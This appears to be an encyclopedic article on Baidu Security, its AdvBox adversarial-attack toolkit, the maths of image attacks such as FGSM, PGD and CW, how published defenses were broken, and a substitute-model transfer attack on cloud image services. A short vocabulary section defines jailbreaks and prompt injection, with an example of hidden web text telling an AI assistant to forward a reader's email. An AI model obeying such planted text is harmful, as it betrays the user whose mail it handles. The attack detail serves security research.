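# Baidu Security's adversarial machine-learning tools and the defenses around ERNIE

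## Baidu's security organization and the terms needed

Baidu Security (百度安全) is the part of the Chinese internet company Baidu that defends the company's own services and sells security products to other firms. Baidu, founded in 2000 and listed in New York and Hong Kong, runs a search engine, a cloud business, a driverless taxi service and a family of AI models called ERNIE. From about 2018 its security researchers published software that fools image-recognition systems, chiefly a toolkit called AdvBox. Since 2023 Baidu Security has also sold defenses for language models, the systems behind chatbots, while Baidu's own chatbot has had to keep its answers within Chinese content rules.

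These problems are quite different, because doctoring a photograph to fool a classifier takes an attacker, while a chatbot can give a forbidden answer to an innocent question. How Baidu Security understands generative models therefore depends on whom it considers the adversary, what it tries to protect and what it counts as a failure. It developed its habits on these points earlier, while working against fraud and intrusion.

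### What Baidu has to protect

Baidu built its business on advertising, and that income is shrinking. Caixin's *Baidu Posts Record Revenue Decline as Ad Business Falters* (2025) reports that online advertising brought in 15.3 billion of Baidu's 31.2 billion yuan of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, down 18 percent from a year earlier. Radar Digital's *Baidu* (2026) reports a further 22 percent drop a year later. Cloud revenue has made up part of the loss. Baidu (2026) reported 8.2 billion yuan from AI cloud infrastructure for the third quarter of 2026, up 94 percent, and put its "AI-powered" business at 53 percent of revenue in its main segment. That share overstates how far the company has moved away from advertising, because it includes "AI-native" marketing. In Baidu's 2025 results, this marketing made up 9.8 billion of the 40 billion yuan of AI-powered revenue. Excluding it lowers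 the AI share for that year from 39 percent to about 29 percent.

Baidu's advertising, search and cloud services are all worth attacking. Advertisers who pay by the click lose money when scripts click on their ads. Someone who pushes a fake bank's page up the search results can steal from the accounts of people who trust the ranking. Cloud customers pay Baidu partly to keep intruders out of the machines they use.

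Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, said in a 2018 interview with Synced (*Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security*) that the company mainly defended its own network and its customers for its first decade, then added mobile products. By 2018 its security work also covered account data, the self-driving system Apollo and the voice assistant DuerOS, and the security division had adopted "AI Security" as its slogan for the year. Zhang considered China a harder market to defend than the United States because of its large underground economy, which reached into telecommunications, payment and finance.

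Conference biographies describe some of the daily work. Thomas Lei Wang, who joined Baidu Security in early 2013, specialized in malware defense, according to Black Hat's *Thomas Lei Wang*. Jinke Liu, who joined in 2014, used machine learning to identify malware, according to Black Hat's *Jinke Liu*. Hai Yang of the Baidu Security Lab worked on fraud, and InfoconDB's *Hai Yang* credits him with helping police trace criminal gangs and with tracking down hundreds of people in the online underground. Speakers usually write their own biographies, so that figure should be treated as an unverified claim. None of the biographies mentions click fraud or scraping (the bulk copying of search results by scripts), though any search company has to deal with both.

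The adversary in this older work is an outsider who wants money. A bookkeeper or system administrator would notice a failure, such as a stolen account or a server that has stopped responding.

### X-Lab, the Blue Team and the products

X-Lab was the research group, and ymjing's *Baidu X-Lab description*, a notice posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2019, described its job as "developing the core security capabilities across Baidu's products and services". Its head was Tao Wei (韦韬), a former associate professor at Peking University, according to HITB GSEC's speaker notice, *Dr. Tao Wei Chief Security Scientist, Baidu*. At least part of the lab was in the United States, since Black Hat's *Tao Wei* lists him at "X-Lab, Baidu USA" for a 2018 talk on physical adversarial attacks, which alter real-world objects instead of image files. X-Lab's AI Model Security Team looked after AdvBox. Hao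 (2020), in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, the slides of a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, listed Wang Yang as the team's leader and Hao Xin himself as a senior researcher.

Much of what these people gave away had nothing to do with AI. InfoconDB's *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao* credits Wei with starting and directing MesaLock Linux, a version of the Linux operating system meant to rule out memory errors, and a kit for writing Rust programs that run in a protected area of an Intel processor. He also started OpenRASP, the best known of the group's defensive tools. RASP stands for "runtime application self-protection". OpenRASP runs inside the application server, whereas a web firewall inspects traffic before it reaches the application and has to predict what the application will do with it. When the program is about to send a query to its database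 or a command to the operating system, OpenRASP checks it against detection rules, written as JavaScript plugins, that determine whether it may run. OpenRASP stops attacks such as SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a database command.

OpenRASP's repository dates from August 2017 and was last changed in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Cankurt, who reviews tools of this kind, reports that OpenRASP causes a slowdown of 1 to 4 percent and considers the project inactive because its last release came out in January 2022.

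Baidu also employs its own attackers, the Baidu Blue Team (百度蓝军), who probe the company's systems for weaknesses. Chinese usage calls the attacking side blue, so this is what English speakers would call a red team. The unit's name appears below Baidu Security's on the title slide of *LLM应用安全探索* ("Exploring the security of LLM applications") by 高磊 (Gao Lei). The rest of Baidu Security's work is commercial and now includes filters and testing services for other companies' language models. Bao Chenfu (包沉浮), who chairs Baidu's security technical committee, is in charge of both the company's network-security planning and its AI-security products, according to CSA Greater China Region's directory of expert members, *专家会员*.

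### Who has left, and what Baidu does not publish

At least two of the people who led this work around 2018 have since left the company. Ma Jie, general manager of Baidu Security in 2018, left in May 2023. He had joined in 2015 after running research at the antivirus firm Rising and founding a security start-up, Anquanbao. Feng, in *Baidu's metaverse chief quits as search engine giant shifts focus to AI*, linked Ma's exit to his other job running Baidu's virtual-world project, which the company had sidelined in favor of generative AI. Baidu declined to comment. Ma reportedly joined the investment firm Sinovation Ventures as a vice president, according to TechNode's *Former Baidu metaverse head joins Kai-Fu Lee's Sinovation Ventures amid AI surge* (2023), which also cited a report linking him to a new AI company, Lingyi Wanwu.

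Tao Wei's departure is harder to date. By 2026 he was a vice president and chief technology security officer at the payments company Ant Group, according to 数据猿's interview with him, *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬*. His entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Tao Wei 0002*, lists Baidu and Ant Group as employers of the same person but gives no dates. Baidu has therefore lost both the chief security scientist who directed X-Lab when it was publishing attack tools and the general manager of those years, who left two months after Baidu introduced its chatbot.

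It is unclear who runs Baidu Security today. In its annual report for 2025, Baidu refers only to "the person in charge of our Security Department", who sits on a Data Management Committee of seven top executives. The general counsel chairs this committee, which reports every quarter to the board's corporate governance and nominating committee. In the same passage, Baidu says it has had no material cybersecurity incident and describes defenses for networks, hosts and applications, but it does not mention language models.

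Baidu publishes very little below that level. The only headcount for the division, 1,200 employees, was reported by Synced in 2018 and predates all of the organization's work on generative AI. Baidu has published no reporting lines for X-Lab, the Blue Team or the product teams. Outsiders cannot tell how many people work on ERNIE's defenses, or whether those who test the models report to those who ship them.

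### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. If a classifier *f* labels an image *x* correctly, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a small limit *ε*, such that *f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*. Without the limit, the attacker could swap in a different picture. Hao gave the example of a slightly altered photograph of a cat that a classifier labeled a toaster with a score of 0.99. Zhang's example in 2018 was a stop sign with adhesive tape in the right places, which an AI system took for a 60 mph speed limit sign.

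How hard it is to find such a change depends on what the attacker can see. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's structure and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Someone who has downloaded an image classifier, for example, can calculate which change to each pixel will push the answer furthest from the truth. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has neither. A customer of a cloud image service, for example, can only send in pictures and read the labels that come back. Cloud services also make attacks harder by resizing or cropping each picture before the model receives it, and by limiting or charging for queries. One black-box method that Hao cited succeeded 95.5 percent of the time but needed an average of 104,342 queries.

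A *transfer attack* avoids most of that expense. The attacker makes the adversarial example on one model and uses it against another, so an altered cat picture that fools a downloaded network may also fool a commercial service whose workings the attacker has never seen. Transfer explains why people at Baidu could disagree about how much adversarial examples mattered. Zhang told Synced that they "cannot be used for large-scale attacks". In 2020 Hao, from the same organization, warned an audience that keeping a model in the cloud gives a false sense of security. If examples transfer well, Hao's view was the stronger one, and his team's evidence comes from experiments on commercial image services.

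Two other terms apply to attacks on language models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, a user who has been refused instructions might ask for them again as dialogue for a character in a play. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model reads and then follows, such as a line of white type on a web page telling any AI assistant to forward the reader's email. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection. Prompt injection closely resembles the database fault that OpenRASP catches, in which a program treats someone's data as a command, but a database language has a strict grammar for telling data and commands apart, which ordinary prose lacks.

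A *guardrail* is a filter outside the model that checks prompts, answers or both. For instance, it can compare every question with a list of banned subjects and return a stock refusal before the model receives the question. Chinese writers translate many of these terms literally, using 越狱 for jailbreak and 护栏 for guardrail. The translations took time to settle. In a magazine issue on the Chinese model DeepSeek, the security company QiAnXin (2025) translated prompt injection as 即时注入, "immediate injection", using the wrong sense of "prompt".

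### One word for safety and security

The word 安全 (*ānquán*) is harder to translate because it covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in this field tend to say "security" when someone is trying to do harm and "safety" when harm may occur unintentionally. Chinese writers can add words to make the distinction, but they don't have to. 百度安全 is "Baidu Security" in English because Baidu translates it that way.

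Hao had to choose between "security" and "safety" when he presented in English. He divided *robustness*, how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are altered, into two kinds. He called it "security-related" when an attacker uses the model itself to compute the alteration, and "safety-related" when weather, blur or a change of light alters the image. 杨, 程 and colleagues used "safety" in the English name of their test of Chinese language models, *M3-SafetyBench*. They divided the 安全 of the Chinese title into "content" 安全 and "functional" 安全.

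English readers are most likely to misunderstand 安全 when it refers to content. "Content" 安全 partly means protection against harmful material, but in China it also includes *content compliance*, the work of keeping generated text within what the law and the regulators allow. Gao's slides for the Blue Team are about attacks on applications of language models, but near the beginning he quotes the Chinese rules on generative AI, which ban content that incites the subversion of state power, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Both topics fall under 安全, so when a Baidu document uses the word, the threat may be an intruder, a user with a clever prompt, or the model's own answer to a plain question about politics, and the reader has to work out which from the context.

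### ERNIE releases, 2023 to 2026

ERNIE ("Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration") is a series of models that Baidu has developed since 2019. The chatbot ERNIE Bot (文心一言) runs on them. Some of the later models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the filters on Baidu's servers don't apply.

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
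|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2023 | ERNIE Bot | Invited testers |
| 31 August 2023 | ERNIE Bot | The public, after regulators gave approval |
| 30 June 2025 | Ten ERNIE 4.5 models | Anyone, as open weights |
| January 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 | Users of Baidu's services, without the weights |
| Spring 2026 | ERNIE 5.1 | Users of Baidu's site and partner platforms, without the weights at launch |
| November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base and Flash Preview | Anyone, if Baidu's "open-source" description holds |

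Baidu's own announcements confirm only some of these release dates. Baidu (2025) gave the June date for the ten open models, three months after it first presented ERNIE 4.5, and its results for the third quarter of 2026 date Flash Preview to November. Both 2023 dates come from press reports of the time. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* dates ERNIE 5.0 to January 2026 and notes that Baidu had not released the weights of either version, so outsiders could not check its claims about them. In September 2024 Baidu renamed the chatbot 文小言 (Wenxiaoyan) in Chinese and began to present it as a search assistant.

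## The AdvBox toolkit

X-Lab was publishing code for attacking AI models more than four years before Baidu launched ERNIE Bot. Most of that code is in AdvBox, a free Python toolkit that makes adversarial examples for image classifiers and includes some defenses against them. Baidu's *AdvBox* (2018), the project's front page on GitHub, lists driverless cars and face recognition as uses where a misread image could have serious consequences. The lab wanted security engineers to run the toolkit on their own companies' models without reprogramming every published attack.

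### The problem AdvBox sets

Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Advbox*, the paper that describes the toolkit, write the definition of an adversarial example in terms of a classifier *F*, a clean image *O* and an altered image *ADV*:

*F(ADV) ≠ F(O)* and *D(ADV, O) < ε*

*D* is the distance between the two images. The adversary is anyone who can compute such an alteration, whatever their motive, whereas Baidu's older security work dealt with people who wanted money. The goal is to protect the model's accuracy, and a single wrong label counts as a failure. The definition does not account for consequences, so a car that runs a stop sign and a photo album that mislabels a cat count as equal failures.

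AdvBox's attacks use three measures of the distance between an original picture and its altered version. The *l₀* distance counts the pixels that changed. The *l₂* distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *l∞* distance is the largest change to any one pixel. The choice of measure matters because the same change can be small by one and large by another. Turning one black pixel white gives an *l₀* distance of 1 and the largest possible *l∞* distance. Brightening the whole picture by one shade gives the largest possible *l₀* distance, because every pixel changes, but the *l∞* distance is tiny and nobody would notice the difference.

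### How the attacks work

The simplest attack in the toolkit is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced at Google. Training a network means adjusting its parameters *θ* to lower the loss *L*, a number that grows as the answers get worse. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture *x* to raise the loss:

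*ADV = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))*

Here *y* is the correct label. The gradient *∇ₓL* gives the direction in which a small change to each input value would increase the loss, and how steeply. The sign function discards the steepness, so each value moves up or down by exactly *ε*. An attacker needs to compute the gradient only once.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. An invented example has 1,000 inputs and labels a picture a cat if their weighted sum is above zero. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.5, and one picture of a cat scores 3. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. The score drops from 3 to −2, so the classifier no longer labels the picture a cat, although no input has changed by more than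 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.5 or −0.5 and the attacker tossed a coin for the direction of each change, the score would typically move by only about 0.16.

The shift grows with the number of inputs, and a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values running from 0 to 1 and *ε* at 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

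They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because the networks behave almost linearly around any given picture. Later evidence counts against this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still works on neural networks, but the arithmetic above is exact only for a linear model.

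Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it their standard attack:

*xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))*

The attacker takes a small step of size *α*, and the projection *Π* moves the result back within *ε* of the original picture if the step went too far. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and steps again. Recomputing the gradient would gain nothing on the invented cat classifier, since a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. In a real network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so an attacker who takes many steps can adjust their direction.

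Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) describe DeepFool in *Foolbox* as a method for finding the nearest wrong label. At each step, it treats the classifier as linear, calculates the image's distance to the boundary of every other class, and moves the image toward the closest one. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change few pixels. It scores each pixel by how strongly it can push the model from the right label to a chosen wrong one, changes only the highest-scoring pixel, and then recomputes the scores.

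CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, treats the attack as a trade between two costs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, write it as

minimize *‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)*, where *ℓ(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, 0)*

*Z(x′)ᵢ* is the network's score for label *i* before it converts its scores into probabilities, and *t* is the label the attacker wants. The second term, *ℓ*, is how far *t*'s score falls below the highest score among the other labels. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and after that the attack can improve only by making the change smaller. A binary search finds the constant *c*, because too low a value leaves the picture's label unchanged and too high a value changes it with more distortion than necessary.

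### Inside the toolkit

Goodman and colleagues built AdvBox around three classes, which in programming are templates for objects. The model class wraps a network so that an attack can get its predictions and gradients in the same way regardless of the framework, the software library used to build and train the network. The attack class contains the methods described above. The adversary class holds the original picture, the altered picture, and the target label if there is one. It accepts the alteration only if the model gets the label wrong.

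These attacks are white-box because they need gradients. For black-box use, AdvBox works with GraphPipe, Oracle software that runs a trained model as a network service. Without programming, the user starts the service with one command and gives AdvBox its address with another. AdvBox then runs a local search, which makes extreme changes to individual pixels, measures how far each one lowers the probability of the correct label, keeps the most effective changes and continues with the neighboring pixels. In Baidu's example, the search took about 100 seconds to change the label of a picture of a mug.

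The attack is black-box in the sense that it never reads the model's gradients, but the person running it has the model file and has started the server. Local search also needs the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not return. The example is a convenience for engineers whose models come from a framework that AdvBox doesn't otherwise support. X-Lab attacked commercial cloud services separately.

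The documents don't make clear exactly which attacks AdvBox contains. The paper lists six, including PGD. Baidu's page for the attack component lists ten and omits PGD, though it includes the basic iterative method, which takes much the same repeated steps. The *AdvBox* entry in a tool catalogue on Edwin Wenink's website says that finding all the advertised attacks in the code takes "some effort" and that the documentation is incomplete.

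### Perceptron and the demonstrations

X-Lab also wrote Perceptron, a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers and object detectors perform on altered pictures. It can test both cloud services and models on the user's own machine. Goodman and colleagues list eight kinds of alteration, of which only the CW attack needs access to the model's inner workings. The others are three kinds of random noise, blur, changes of brightness, rotation and bad weather. An attacker could use any of these, but a dirty lens or a rainy day can produce similar pictures. Hao would call most of the resulting failures "safety-related", since they can happen without an adversary. Perceptron therefore covers a broader range of failures than the definition at the start of the paper. Goodman and colleagues do not report how any model scored on it.

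The X-Lab researchers demonstrated a white-box attack on FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition model that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Two photographs with similar lists should show the same person. Because such a system has no fixed set of labels to target, the researchers replaced the usual loss with the distance between lists and followed its gradient. The paper includes one example of a face that the system misidentifies after the attack. This shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does, or whether it would still work if the altered picture were printed and photographed. The lab did carry out a physical attack with its "Stealth T-shirt", which hides the wearer from an object detector.

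AdvBox also includes a script for detecting deepfakes, pictures or videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. The user sends the material to Baidu's servers, which check it for free. Here the adversary is the forger, and Baidu is protecting people who might believe the fake. Baidu made its attack code open source but kept the detector on its own servers. This makes it harder for forgers to use the detector's gradients to make fakes that pass, but it also means that outsiders can test the detector only by sending it material, and the paper gives no error rate to compare their results with.

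### What AdvBox added to earlier toolkits

Goodman and colleagues compare AdvBox with several predecessors and competitors: CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and DEEPSEC, a platform for testing attacks and defenses against each other. They credit AdvBox in particular with supporting attacks on commercial machine-learning services and attacks in realistic scenarios such as face recognition. Both features are useful to an engineer trying to convince a manager that adversarial attacks are a real problem, but they apply known attacks and do not add a new one.

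The attack component builds on the first version of Foolbox, as Baidu acknowledges in the paper and on GitHub. Rauber and colleagues, who wrote Foolbox at the University of Tübingen, complained that, as of 2017, many published attacks were available for only one framework or had no code at all, and that implementations of the same attack differed in their details. For example, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, which may only be a slip in the write-up. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats the version without the sign as a separate method, and two laboratories using the two formulas would get different results for "FGSM".

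Foolbox has separate modules for models, success criteria, distances, attacks and the resulting adversarial examples. AdvBox kept the models, attacks and adversaries as its main classes and made misclassification the criterion. It did not take over Foolbox's main idea about measurement, at least in the paper. Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that fools it:

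*R = ⟨ρ(x)⟩*, where *ρ(x)* is the minimum of *d(x, x + δ)* over all *δ* that make *x + δ* adversarial

In practice, nobody can find the exact smallest change that fools a model. An attack may fail because it is weak, not because the model is robust, so they advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change. A toolkit with few attacks will tend to make models look more robust than they are.

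AdvBox extended Foolbox's coverage to PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own framework. In 2017, Foolbox supported TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet. Its design made further frameworks easy to add, so supporting PaddlePaddle was probably not difficult, but it mattered to companies that had built their models on PaddlePaddle and had no ready way to attack them. Baidu later added AdvSDK, a smaller kit that makes adversarial examples for PaddlePaddle only.

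### How the six defenses held up

Besides the attacks, AdvBox contains six defenses, and X-Lab did not invent any of them.

| Defense | What the defender does |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Reduces the number of color shades before classifying, so that similar values merge |
| Spatial smoothing | Evens out each pixel with its neighbors before classifying |
| Label smoothing | Trains on softened labels, for example 0.9 for "cat" instead of 1 |
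| Gaussian augmentation | Adds random noise to the training pictures |
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples, with their correct labels |

Researchers had already broken four of the six defenses when X-Lab opened its repository in August 2018. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around a known defense, broke three of those four.

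Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing were defeated together. Their inventors had reported that squeezing alone stopped 84 to 100 percent of the adversarial examples they tried. They also combined the two methods into a detector, which classifies a picture before and after squeezing and rejects it if the answers differ too much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes how to get past both. The attacker searches for a picture that the model still misclassifies after squeezing, and then for one where the answers before and after squeezing agree. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the detector more easily by increasing the strength of existing attacks, which still distorted the pictures very little. They tested this on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes).

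Gaussian augmentation has a weakness because random noise mostly cancels out, as the invented cat classifier shows. A model trained on noisy pictures therefore hardly ever sees the coordinated change an attacker would make. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 with two other kinds of random noise. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4 percent of FGSM examples, and the networks trained on noise misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent.

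Carlini and Wagner attacked the Gaussian version in November 2017. They couldn't obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defense from its description. The ordinary CW attack succeeded every time. The noise forced the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average *l₂* distance from 2.04 to 2.66 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10, but these changes were no easier for people to see.

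Thermometer encoding, a cleverer idea, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like mercury passing six marks out of ten. The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, which breaks up the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It also leaves an attacker without a usable gradient, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that it had seemed to work only for this reason. Their attack succeeded by running each picture forward through the real encoding but calculating an approximate gradient, as if the encoding were a smooth ramp.

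Thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 50 percent under attack on CIFAR-10, with no pixel allowed to change by more than about 8 shades in 256. The new attack reduced it to zero. The best version combined the encoding with adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from a claimed 80 percent to 30. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 percent, so the encoding had made the model easier to fool. This happened because the training examples came from a weak attack, and the model never learned to resist a strong one.

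In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67 percent, while the inventors' white-box attack lowered it only to 80 percent. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it. Athalye and colleagues recommend checking for this pattern, and they found the same underlying fault, a defense that merely hides the gradient, in seven of the nine defenses they examined. One of the seven, which they also bypassed, was a set of input transformations for larger photographs that included a reduction in color depth, as feature squeezing does. They did not include label smoothing among the nine.

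Adversarial training held up better. Mądry and colleagues state it as a contest between two players:

minimize over *θ* the average of *max L(θ, x + δ, y)*, where the maximum is over all permitted changes *δ*

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each picture. In the outer part, the defender adjusts the parameters so that the model does well even on the changed pictures. In practice the defender uses PGD to find bad changes, trains on the resulting pictures, and repeats. This doesn't hide the gradient, so a failed attack is some evidence that the model has resisted it. Training against a strong attack also seems to protect against weaker ones. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient-based methods won't find something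 far worse.

Their CIFAR-10 model still classified only 46 percent of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried, while their MNIST model classified 89 percent correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute these claims, but they noted that adversarial training was hard to do on large photographs and gave limited protection against changes measured with a different distance metric. The French computer scientist Jamal Atif put the best result for image classification at 45 percent in a talk that VentureBeat quoted in its article on the AdvBox paper. All of these figures are several years old and are a poor guide to the best classifiers of 2025 or 2026.

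Baidu's list of defenses did not reflect any of this. The toolkit had five of them in December 2018. X-Lab added the sixth, thermometer encoding, at least ten months after Athalye and colleagues had reduced its accuracy under attack to zero. Goodman and colleagues present all six in 2020 but give no accuracy figures and cite none of the four papers that broke them. Their only hint that one defense might be stronger than the others is a remark that researchers often use adversarial training as a baseline. A researcher might well want broken defenses to practice attacking, but Baidu also advertised AdvBox as a way to harden models in commercial use. An engineer who used it for that purpose and chose Gaussian augmentation would have got almost no protection.

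### Dates, users and PaddleSleeve

Sources differ on when AdvBox began. Ecosyste.ms dates the GitHub repository to 8 August 2018, but Goodman and colleagues cite AdvBox as a work of March 2018. Earlier code may explain the gap, since Baidu's references for the attack component include a folder of adversarial examples in PaddlePaddle's general model collection. By December 2018 AdvBox was at version 0.4 and ran on Python 2.7, with support for Python 3 added later.

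On the package site PyPI, Baidu describes AdvBox as widely used inside the company, but it does not support the claim by naming a product that X-Lab tested or a flaw that the toolkit exposed. There is little evidence of use elsewhere. Baidu lists four papers under the heading "Who use/cite AdvBox" without separating those that used the toolkit from those that only cited it. Goodman and colleagues make that distinction in their own paper, where they thank one outside group for using AdvBox and three others, among them the DEEPSEC team, for citing it.

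The project is now dormant. Ecosyste.ms' *AdvBox*, an index entry from May 2026, shows 1,393 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and no new code for more than three years. The last change was on 15 February 2023, a month before Baidu introduced ERNIE Bot. Even that change may have been automatic, since a program that updates dependencies had opened 36 of the project's 63 pull requests. A single account made 300 of the 351 recorded changes, so the project may have stopped because one person moved on, without any decision by Baidu. Some parts were never finished. According to the catalogue on Wenink's site, the page for AdvDetect, which should have explained how to spot adversarial examples in large datasets, was empty.

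PaddlePaddle later had another toolkit, PaddleSleeve, whose repository dates from May 2021 and last changed in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Several of the PaddleSleeve features listed in PaddlePaddle's security policy repeat AdvBox's work, including tests with adversarial examples, tests with simulated natural conditions, and adversarial training. Others test for privacy risks to the people whose data trained the model. A model-reversing test checks whether an attacker can reconstruct training data from the model, and a membership-inference test checks whether an attacker can tell that a particular person's record was in that data.

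PaddleSleeve took over much of what AdvBox did for PaddlePaddle users, though it is unclear whether Baidu meant it as a replacement. The two projects overlapped for almost two years. PaddleSleeve attracted far less attention than AdvBox, with 77 stars in late 2024. An outside group called AgentMaker had started its own PaddlePaddle attack library in April 2021, a few weeks before PaddleSleeve appeared. Ecosyste.ms records that library's last change in November 2021.

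## Attacks on cloud image services and smart cameras

AdvBox works best on a model that its user already has. In 2019 and 2020, X-Lab also attacked the image services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai sell over the internet, whose models it did not have. Hao Xin presented the main attack at Black Hat Asia on 2 October 2020. Liu (2019) had shown it 16 months earlier at the DEF CON China conference, in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*. Liu Yan, who started AdvBox, publishes as Dou Goodman, and Goodman (2020) described the attack in a paper with the same title.

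### Why a cloud service is hard to attack

A customer of a cloud service can't compute the model's gradients, and the operator doesn't say how the service resizes, crops or blurs a picture before classifying it. A calculated change to one pixel may disappear when the service averages that pixel with its neighbors.

Each attempt also costs money. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a study led from Zhejiang University, listed prices for 1,000 queries that ranged from $0.17 at Baidu to $1.50 at Google. At those prices, the query-based attack that Hao cited, which averaged 104,342 queries, would cost about $18 per picture at Baidu and $157 at Google. An operator might also notice a customer who sends about 100,000 versions of the same picture.

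A transfer attack avoids most of these queries, but the attacker needs a public model that performs the same task as the hidden one. Plenty of public models recognize cats. Goodman pointed out that there were too few for pornography or violence, which attackers are more likely to care about.

### Training a substitute

Hao's solution was to build a substitute for the hidden model. He started with ResNet-152, a public network trained to recognize everyday objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The attacker sends the target service the pictures they intend to alter, records its labels, and reduces them to "cat" or "not cat". They then retrain only the substitute's last layer to give the same answers. Next they run PGD on the substitute, where they can compute gradients, and send the altered pictures to the service. This takes about two queries per picture, one to get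 the label and one to deliver the attack.

X-Lab also changed the loss that PGD tries to raise. A network of this kind processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where it found certain patterns. Early layers respond to edges and lines, late ones to parts such as eyes and noses. In simplified notation, Goodman's loss is

*L = class loss + β · ‖φ(ADV) − φ(O)‖₂*

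where *O* is the original picture, *ADV* is the altered one and *φ* is the feature map of the last such layer. The class loss grows as the substitute's score for a wrong label overtakes its score for the right one. The other term grows as the two feature maps move apart, and *β* sets how much that counts. The attack therefore changes the label and also damages the evidence of eyes and a nose on which the label depends. X-Lab called the method FFL-PGD, for "fast feature map loss". Hao's version in the talk gave different weights to different layers.

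The extra term should help because two networks can have different boundaries between cats and other animals while still relying on similar features. Goodman assumed that the commercial services were built on the same few public networks as everyone else's models. That was plausible in 2019, but he had no way to check it.

### What a hundred cats can show

The test used 100 photographs of cats, and an attack succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat". Hao claimed a success rate of over 90 percent across the four services, though the paper gives the rate as "over 90%" in some places and "almost 90%" in others. For comparison, X-Lab tried an ensemble attack, which looks for one alteration that fools several public networks at once. It succeeded less than half the time on Amazon, Google and Clarifai, and Hao blamed the services' resizing and cropping.

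Microsoft is missing from that last list, and its results are hard to interpret because its service gave the right top label for only 58 of the 100 unaltered cat images. An attacker who changed nothing would have had a 42 percent success rate. The other three services recognized between 97 and 99 of the images.

The comparison with the ensemble attack doesn't isolate the effect of the feature-map term, because the ensemble also lacked a substitute trained for the task. Plain PGD on the same substitute is a fairer comparison, and FFL-PGD beat it at every strength tested. But FFL-PGD also changed the pictures more, as measured by PSNR, a standard score based on the average squared change. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that the *l₂* size of a change, which PSNR also reflects, was much more closely related to successful transfer than its *l∞* size. Some of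 FFL-PGD's advantage may therefore come from larger changes.

These changes could be visible. X-Lab accepted any picture with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 20 decibels, which allows a root-mean-square change in pixel values of up to about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

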